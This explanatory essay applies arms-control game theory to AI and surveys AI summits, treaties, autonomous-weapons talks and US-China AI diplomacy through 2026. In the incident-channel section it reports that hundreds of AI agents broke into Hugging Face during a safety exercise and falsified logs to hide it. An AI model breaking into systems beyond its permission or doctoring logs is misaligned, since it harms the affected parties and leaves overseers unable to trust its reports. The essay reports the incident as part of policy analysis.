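# Agreements between rivals: why voluntary pledges fail under competition and what makes a treaty hold

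## Why rivals break promises that both would prefer to keep

An agreement between rivals is a bargain in which competitors, who may even be preparing to fight each other, accept limits on their own conduct in exchange for the same limits on the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles this way, and nearly every country joined in phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments and companies building advanced AI face a similar problem. Many of them call the technology dangerous, and each worries about slowing down alone. So far they have mostly responded with declarations and voluntary pledges.

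A voluntary pledge is a public promise that creates no legal duty and sets no penalty for breaking it. A binding treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law, whether or not anything enforces them. Legal force alone does not explain why some promises hold and others fail, since some pledges have held for decades and states have secretly broken binding treaties. The first question is therefore why a party would keep any promise when nobody can force it to.

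### The prisoners' dilemma

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pause their most advanced AI work or continue it, without knowing what the other has decided. The numbers below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers. They show how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country faces the same numbers.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
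|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If the rival pauses, the country gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing in secret. If the rival advances, the country gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is better in both cases, so the country doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma.

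Neither government is malicious or confused, and both may have meant their promise to pause. But the promise doesn't change any of the four payoffs. Race pressure, the incentive to keep advancing because a rival that advances alone would gain a large advantage, is still the difference between 1.0 and 0.6. Each government also still hopes to get ahead, which is the difference between 3.2 and 2.5.

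Gan presents the numbers as illustrative. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one of them breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that successfully advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The country that breaks away doubles its share of control in exchange for a catastrophe risk ten percentage points higher. Readers who find that trade absurd will suspect that this is the wrong game, and that objection matters a great deal.

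### What a chance of getting caught does

The first way out is to change what cheating is worth. A breakout is a secret or sudden breach meant to win a decisive lead before others can respond. Let *q* be the probability that the rival discovers the breakout while it can still do something about it. If it does, it drops its own restraint, and both countries are back in the race at 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheat collects 3.2. On average, then, cheating is worth

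1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*) = 3.2 − 2.2*q*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so complying makes sense only if the expected payoff from cheating, 3.2 − 2.2*q*, is at most 2.5. The chance of detection, *q*, must therefore be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. Even if inspectors miss two breakouts in three, cheating is still a bad bet, because the cheat loses much more if caught (1.5) than it gains if not (0.7).

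The share of breakouts the rival must catch rises with the value of a successful one. If a successful breakout were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the rival would have to catch about 63 percent of them.

The threat to punish cheating has to be believable. When the wronged country discovers a breach, it can restart its own program and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6, so it restarts. But if racing were so dangerous that it was worth only 0.5, the wronged country would rather wait, and a cheat that knew this would have nothing to fear from discovery, however good the inspectors were. Making a race look more frightening therefore helps up to a point, because it makes the punishment worse, but past that point the victim would no longer carry the punishment out. Gan derives the exact condition, which is that answering a breach must be worth more to the victim than waiting.

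Cheating stops being profitable once it has a 32 percent chance of failing, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that couldn't survive a successful breakout will want much better odds than that, even if its rival looks perfectly rational. Improving the odds costs money, which reduces the gain from cooperating, and the time left to respond can shrink as a pause goes on.

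### The stag hunt

Now change a single number. Let a secret advance be worth 2.3 instead of 3.2, and leave everything else alone.

If the rival pauses, pausing (2.5) now beats advancing (2.3). If the rival advances, advancing (1.0) still beats pausing (0.6). Each side's best choice is therefore to do what the other does. This is the stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust dilemma. Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* traces the story to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, and each must choose without knowing what the other has chosen. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who worries that the other has gone after a hare will go after one too.

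A country does at least as well by complying as by cheating only if the chance that its rival complies is two-thirds or more. Complying leaves it 0.2 better off than cheating if the rival complies, and 0.4 worse off if the rival cheats. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, complying is at least as good as cheating when 0.2*p* ≥ 0.4 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≥ 2/3. If both governments think the chance is lower than that, both will abandon the agreement, even though both would prefer to keep it.

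In the prisoners' dilemma, a country will cheat even on a rival it fully trusts, because cheating brings the largest gain when the rival complies. Deterring it takes some penalty. In the stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping the bargain, so reassurance can be enough. Inspections still help by reassuring each side that the other is complying, and even a public promise might help if it raises the rival's estimate that the country will comply from 60 percent to 70.

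Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the AI powers are in a stag hunt. People who want to race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that such an advantage would give rivals reason to attack the project before it finishes. An AI stronger than every army would also be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overturn the government that paid for it. A state that understood these risks wouldn't want to build superintelligence even if it could do so unopposed, and would race only because it expected others to.

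In one example, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad. A state that cares above all about survival goes ahead. If inspections or some other measure reduced the 20 percent chance to below 10 percent, the same state with the same values would hold back.

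This is a good argument against a certain kind of hawk, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Gan assumes that advancing alone beats pausing together, and Katzke and Futerman deny it. In Gan's formula, with everything else fixed, the answer depends on the chance that a lone advance ends in catastrophe. At 20 percent, the lone advance is worth 3.2. At 34 percent it is worth 2.5, the same as mutual restraint, and above that the game is no longer a prisoners' dilemma. At 38 percent it is worth 2.3, and the payoff for the country that waits also falls, from 0.6 to about 0.4, so the trust that country needs rises from two-thirds to about 74 percent. Two governments that agree about everything else are therefore playing different games if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five and the other at two in five.

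A government that thinks it is in a stag hunt may face a rival that thinks they are in a prisoners' dilemma. A pledge that would reassure the first gives the second a chance to gain by cheating, and neither can directly check what the other believes. That seems like a reason to want a way to detect violations even when one's own side needs only reassurance.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoners' dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of cooperation between states. One gap is that each table describes a single choice, while governments normally deal with each other again the next year. Suppose the two countries play the original game repeatedly, and any cheating ends cooperation for good. A country that cheats gains 0.7 in that round and loses 1.5 in every later one, so complying is the better choice if the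 chance of another round is at least 32 percent, the same threshold as before. The chance is well above that in most relations between states, which may be why states cooperate much more than the single table would suggest.

AI might be an exception. If breaking an agreement once could win a permanent lead, there would be no later round in which to punish the violation, and the single-round payoff table would be the right model. Finke (2026) raises a similar problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He expects damage to a state's reputation to be the main deterrent to violations where no party can technically shut down another's AI development. But a good reputation is most valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it.

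### Arming for safety

The fear in the stag hunt can arise without anyone having bad intentions. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, gave the standard account of how. With no authority above states to protect them, each looks after its own security, and many of the things that make one state safer make its neighbors less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. For example, a government builds a huge cluster of computers because it's afraid of falling behind. Its rival sees the cluster, can't see the motive, and builds a bigger one. Both are now less secure than when they started.

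Jervis also identified conditions that make cooperation more likely, and they fit the table closely. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm (a payoff above 0.6), when exploiting others brings little gain (below 3.2), when mutual cooperation brings large benefits (above 2.5), when mutual cheating is bad for both (below 1.0), and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Negotiators can work on each condition separately. For instance, a country with strong defenses or good backup plans loses less if its rival cheats, which makes signing easier.

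His other two conditions concern technology. The dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Whether AI meets the second condition is disputed. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out clearly from civilian uses of AI, much like the weapons programs that inspectors managed to monitor in the past. That may be true of a whole project, but it's less clearly true of the hardware because, as Gan points out, serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all use the same chips. An inspector could count a country's chips to learn how much it could do, but would still have to find out what it was using them for.

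Inspection can also make a country less secure. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who think arms control is rare because the openness that would prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses.

None of this requires the two sides to like each other. According to Gan's summary, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, writing in 1961 about nuclear weapons, defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. On their definition, hostility is the normal setting for arms control, so distrust between two governments is an objection only to agreements that depend on trust.

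### What "binding" means

People often respond to a weak pledge by asking for a binding one. In international law, "binding" means something narrower than "impossible to get out of," though people can easily take it that way.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to take on a legal duty, not on its title, so an "accord" or an "exchange of notes" can be a treaty and a grand declaration can fail to be one. Each state must also consent to be bound, by signature, ratification or some other agreed step. Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state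 that has only signed still has a smaller duty not to wreck the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. The definition doesn't cover agreements made by companies, so no safety promise by an AI developer is a treaty.

Making an agreement legally binding has some consequences. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, note that under a binding agreement a state can make legal claims, use legal procedures and seek legal remedies, while under a non-binding one it can only complain in moral terms and apply political pressure. An injured state may also take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing equivalent concessions or suspending aid. Abbott and colleagues are cautious about how much this matters in practice and say the question needs more research. Their best evidence is that governments take great care over whether the texts they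 sign are binding, presumably for a reason.

The consequences of breaking a treaty are perhaps weaker than a newcomer would hope. The United Nations convention defines a "material" breach as one that repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. After such a breach of a two-party treaty, the injured party may terminate or suspend it. If the treaty has more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender on its own. In some treaties, one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and any party may then suspend its own obligations. A treaty to pause AI development would very likely be of this kind.

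The law permits the victim to stop complying, which in the payoff table is the return to the race at 1.0. That can be enough to deter a violation, but only if the victim finds out in time, and the law itself provides no way to detect one. Suspending a treaty is also slow. Except in cases of special urgency, a state that wants to do so is supposed to give notice and allow at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one within twelve months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to start a conciliation procedure. Only disputes about the few rules of international law that no treaty may override can go to the International Court of Justice at the request of one side.

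As Abbott and colleagues explain, a state can pursue a claim through diplomacy or through whatever formal procedures the states involved have accepted. A government that hasn't accepted a court's authority can't be made to appear before it, and no world police force exists to carry out a judgment against a great power. Enforcement, meaning whatever leaves a party worse off for breaking an agreement, therefore has to come from the other parties, the loss of some benefit, or embarrassment. Making an agreement a treaty doesn't guarantee any of these, and a voluntary pledge can have all of them.

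Because "binding" can mean many things, Abbott and colleagues split hard law into three dimensions. Obligation is whether the parties accept a legal duty. Precision is how clearly the rules spell out what the parties must and mustn't do. Delegation is whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, the authority to interpret and apply the rules. Their examples show that each can be high or low regardless of the others.

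| Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security in Europe | Low | High | Low |
| Balance of power between states | Low | Low | Low |

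In their arms treaties, the two superpowers took on precise legal duties about the weapons they cared most about, but gave no outside body real authority over them. Precision matters more without a court, because the people who interpret a vague rule are then usually the ones it is meant to restrain, and they tend to read it in their own favor. But a precise rule isn't necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues compare a 55-mile-an-hour limit with a sign that reads "drive slowly." If drivers would have gone at 50 anyway, the vague sign may slow them down more.

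Most arms control treaties include a withdrawal clause, which sets the terms on which a party may lawfully leave. The usual wording, borrowed from the 1963 test ban treaty, lets a state leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Including a clause avoids disputes over whether withdrawal is allowed. If a treaty has no exit terms, by default a party can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. A state can also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but that test is hard to meet.

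Withdrawal clauses are useful because governments may refuse to enter an agreement they can't leave, and because open withdrawal gives the other parties some warning, which a breakout doesn't. How much warning to require is debatable. Finke suggests four months for an agreement limiting AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long and the parties would need time to stay ahead of an outsider who was catching up. That would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

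### Interests, and five questions

Discussions of AI treaties often stall because people think the United States and China share too few values to agree on anything important. Some arrangements do depend on shared values. For example, a group of allies that settles every question by consensus becomes less effective as its members disagree more. If the group needs a unanimous vote to respond to a breach, one member who sympathizes with the offender can block the response.

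The other kind of arrangement is a self-enforcing agreement, whose terms make it in each party's own interest to join and comply, with no authority above them. If one side cheats, the other can decide how to respond without a vote. In Gan's table both countries prefer 2.5 to 1.0, and their reasons don't have to match. One might fear losing control of AI, and the other might fear what its rival's army would do with it. Different motives can cause trouble later, though. Finke observes that the parties have to agree on what originally worried them before they can decide when to relax a limit on AI.

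An agreement of this kind lives or dies by its terms, and one can ask the same five questions of any of them, pledge or treaty:

1. What is forbidden? A clear line lets the parties recognize a breach. It also matters how deep the agreement goes, meaning how far it requires them to depart from what they would have done without it. A promise to refrain from something nobody wanted to do is easy to keep.
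2. How would a breach be seen? This is the question of verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, from satellites to inspectors on site. It sets the *q* in the 32 percent.
3. What would answer it? The answer has to arrive within the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the moment when it is too late to do anything, and giving it has to be worth the victim's while.
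4. What does leaving cost? If a party can walk out overnight and lose nothing, it hardly needs to cheat. If it can never leave, it may never sign.
5. Why would a rival join? It has to expect more from the agreement, after paying its share of the costs, than from carrying on without one.

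## Declarations and talks on AI between governments

Since late 2023, governments have produced a series of declarations on AI, one binding treaty and a few understandings between the United States and China. None of them limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, and most forbid nothing. This makes the rest of the five questions hard to apply. If no act counts as a breach, there is nothing to detect or respond to, and a party loses nothing by leaving because the agreement never required anything of it.

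### The summits

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Who backed the main text | Who stayed out | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major AI power | Identify shared risks, develop national policies, meet again |
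| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | Work toward thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | US and UK | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No major AI power | Take part in voluntary projects to spread AI's benefits |

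In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China both warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." But the declaration did not require governments to change anything at home.

The ministers in Seoul came closer to a real limit by agreeing to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. One of their examples was a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group develop chemical or biological weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France, and sixteen AI companies made parallel promises. An agreed threshold would have started to answer the first question, what is forbidden, but the Paris statement didn't contain one.

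Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The United States seems to have objected to regulation in general. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

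Refusing to sign a declaration that requires nothing is a little odd. Governments may expect even a vague text to cause them trouble later, when allies or campaigners quote it back at them. Or they may see refusing as an easy way to impress voters and companies at home. Either way, the refusals are evidence that these declarations have some effect, since governments wouldn't bother to turn down a text that had none.

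A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, declared, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This didn't contradict the signature, because the declaration didn't govern anything. But the depth of the commitments doesn't fully explain who signed. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, where the commitments went slightly further, while the United States declined to sign in Paris even though that statement committed countries to very little.

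### A binding treaty with large exemptions

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty on the first day. China took no part in negotiating it.

Parties to the convention promise that the AI systems they use will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the exemptions matter more for the problem of racing. The convention doesn't cover national defense. Parties also don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security interests, although that work must still respect international law. Research on systems that aren't yet available for use is mostly excluded too, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. For private companies, each government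 may either apply the convention's duties directly or handle the risks by other suitable means. Two countries could therefore race to train the most powerful military AI without breaching the convention.

The duties that remain are broad principles. During drafting, the EU's data protection supervisor warned that countries would apply such general provisions differently. The only verification is each government's report on itself to a conference of the parties, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss a problem and make recommendations, and governments are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no penalties, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. A country whose laws already protect these rights can join without giving up much.

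Even this treaty has been slow to come into force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council, and it still didn't have them a year after it opened for signature.

The convention is binding but shallow. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, like the 1985 ozone convention.

### The consensus rule in the autonomous-weapons talks

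Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Governments have discussed what to do about these weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has separate protocols for different weapons, and according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the existing ones cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Supporters of a ban want a new protocol for autonomous weapons.

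The difficulty is that the parties work by consensus, so a single objection stops a text, however many others are in favor. In November 2026 the 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Under a two-thirds rule they would probably have won. But the proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open formal treaty negotiations failed because the United States, Russia and Israel, among others, opposed binding commitments.

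A party can also use the rule to slow the talks down. Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the diplomats reached their compromise after 4 a.m. on the last night, November 21. They gave a group of government experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

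Reactions depended on what people had thought was possible. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisted a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road."

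A government with a veto can stop all the others from writing the rule in that forum. It doesn't need the veto to avoid being bound, since no treaty binds a state that hasn't consented to it. But blocking the rule could matter to a military power that expects a treaty to turn public opinion against its weapons whether it joins or not. The veto also gives the least willing government the most influence over the wording, because the others have to write something it will accept.

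Supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons can also seek one through the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. A News reported that in October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Canada and its partners similarly negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the consensus talks. They got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A majority treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise hold well among the states that signed it but do little to reduce the pressure on the biggest militaries to race each other. The consensus rule keeps those militaries in the talks but lets any of them block a binding text.

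A second problem with a clear ban is that breaches would be hard to detect. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. But as A News explains, a weapon's autonomy depends on what it does, not how it looks. One drone may leave every targeting decision to a remote operator while a similar one makes the decision itself, and public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a given attack. An inspector who counted drones would learn little about how autonomous they were or how much people were involved in their attacks.

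### Voluntary rules for militaries

Other governments have tried to get around the deadlock with pledges that don't require ratification. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Those that endorsed it agree, among other things, that armed forces should test their AI systems, that senior officials should oversee the most consequential ones, and that people should be able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways.

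The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, but support for the summits' declarations has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 supported the next text in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma.

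These texts have most of the weaknesses of the AI summit declarations, though they cover more specific conduct. An army that skips its testing clearly breaks a promise, but other countries would rarely find out, and the declarations set out no consequences if they do.

### The United States and China on nuclear weapons

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to an AI race, have also made promises directly to each other. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

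The statement is clear by the standards of AI diplomacy in forbidding either country to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover AI that detects incoming missiles, or AI that recommends a response to a president who has ten minutes to decide. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, and the statement sets no penalty for a breach. It will probably hold anyway, because neither leader seems to have a reason to give up this decision.

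The statement might still be useful. A government that suspected its rival of automating its nuclear forces could feel pressure to automate its own so that it could respond as fast. This is the fear that drives the stag hunt, where a promise can help by making each side a bit more confident in the other. Nobody can measure how much confidence a sentence in a summit readout creates, but a verbal promise works best when neither side wants to do what it rules out.

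### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Talks on other uses of AI resumed under President Donald Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

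At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to the term, but China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

The channel is a promise to talk, and it doesn't restrict what either country builds. The nearest thing to a breach would be failing to tell the other side about an incident it should have known about. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information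 on that question, on who would staff the channel, or on what either side should do after receiving a warning.

The US-funded broadcaster VOA recalled that nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and had tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, China would have seen American software breaking in and covering its tracks, and would have had to decide whether the United States had attacked it. A quick message from Washington might have prevented a very bad decision.

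To send that message, the American government would have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Companies may not know right away either. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 says that the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and that OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, so even an honest government couldn't have warned anyone before then.

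The country receiving the message must also decide whether to believe it. A country that had launched a deliberate attack would have every reason to call it an accident, so the claim means little without evidence such as logs. But logs could reveal how a company's most advanced systems work, the usual drawback of openness in arms control. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

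The channel is still a reasonable idea. A rival has good reason to join, since each country gains from hearing about the other's accidents and gives up little in return. That is probably why the countries were able to agree on it.

### The Shenzhen understanding

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of these talks, set out his aims for them on November 10, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which drew on his prepared remarks, he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," and he warned against illusions about their differences. Only the American side publicly put these topics on the agenda, and EconoTimes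 reported that China's summary of the planned dialogue didn't list them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he described in several ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions," and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

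These are three different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive, during which a swarm of drones picks its own targets. This satisfies the third rule, because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first, because the drones made military decisions with no human involved. It breaks the second only if one drone strike counts as a major action. "Involved" is as vague as "major action", since an officer who presses "approve" every two seconds on whatever a computer recommends is involved in some sense.

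VOA reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it includes no specific rule about military operations. The public evidence for that rule is therefore one government's description of a private conversation. Bessent may well have described it accurately, but the two sides will have no shared text to consult if they disagree about what they promised.

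The understanding also does poorly on most of the other questions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has said how it would respond to a breach or how a party would leave, though a party may be able to leave an unwritten understanding simply by no longer mentioning it.

The loosest reading is easy to follow, because few commanders want a computer to start a war on its own. The strictest reading would conflict with what both militaries are doing. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its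 decisions so that it can act before its enemies. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. Competition would put the strict rule, which nobody has written down, under pressure because an army that waits for a human loses time to one that doesn't.

### What each government says about falling behind

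The American government has said openly that it wants to stay ahead of China in AI. In May, while his delegation was discussing guardrails in Beijing, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why China wanted to talk. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article that the office of Senator Jim Banks republished. He repeated that "We must stay ahead" in his November interview on the Shenzhen understanding.

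Trump has been blunter. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and he accused unnamed opponents of wanting to stop American progress because the country was ahead. He put the lead at one to two years. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Shenzhen, he announced some "joint guardrails" but also told reporters, "whoever wins SI wins." If he means that literally, he sees AI as a game with one decisive round, the hardest kind to cooperate in.

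But he hasn't ruled out every limit. Frudd also quotes him as saying that both countries want "moderate regulations for safety purposes," as long as they don't destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation." Together, these remarks leave room for rules that place little burden on the United States, and everything it has agreed to so far fits that description.

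China's leaders talk in public much more about safety than about winning. At the White House in September, Xi said the United States and China had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, as quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Before the meeting, Trump had said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is." But in a 2017 national plan, China's government called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China a leading world center for AI innovation by 2030.

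The contrast between them may have more to do with their positions than with their characters. If both countries accepted a cap on how powerful AI systems may be, the one behind could keep working until it reached the cap, while the leader would have to stop advancing and would lose its advantage even if both complied. Gan's payoff table leaves this problem out because it treats the two countries as identical. The problem gives an American official a reason to suspect a Chinese proposal for limits even when China is sincere about the danger. In remarks reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which also complicates any talks on cooperation.

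The United States is also slowing its rival without an agreement. On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, which they had been renting in data centers abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent defended the restrictions in the same interview in which he announced the understanding on military AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times (2026) expected further curbs to push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, the restrictions could eventually weaken one source of American leverage,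 although Bessent thinks China's own chips are many years behind.

### Whether declarations lead to treaties

Defenders of this diplomacy argue that before governments can agree on a treaty, their officials have to know whom to call, agree on what the words mean and get used to discussing a subject they would rather keep secret. They don't usually claim that a declaration can stop a race. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the November talks was to begin comparing how each country sees the risks. McGuire doubts that the relationship can bear much more than it already has, but still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

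Some of these declarations and talks have led to further cooperation. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Several of them also set up institutes to test advanced models and connected these in a network. In the weapons talks, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the Geneva conference began, which gives the next two years of talks a starting point. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and China went from one sentence about nuclear weapons to a regular dialogue, even though the American president changed. But the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul never appeared in Paris, and the military AI summits lost support over time.

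Cold War arms control offers a better example than anything in AI so far of voluntary pledges followed by a binding treaty. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which wasn't legally binding, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. In 1986, again without a treaty, the same states lowered that troop threshold and agreed to let each other inspect suspicious activity on site, with no right of refusal. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

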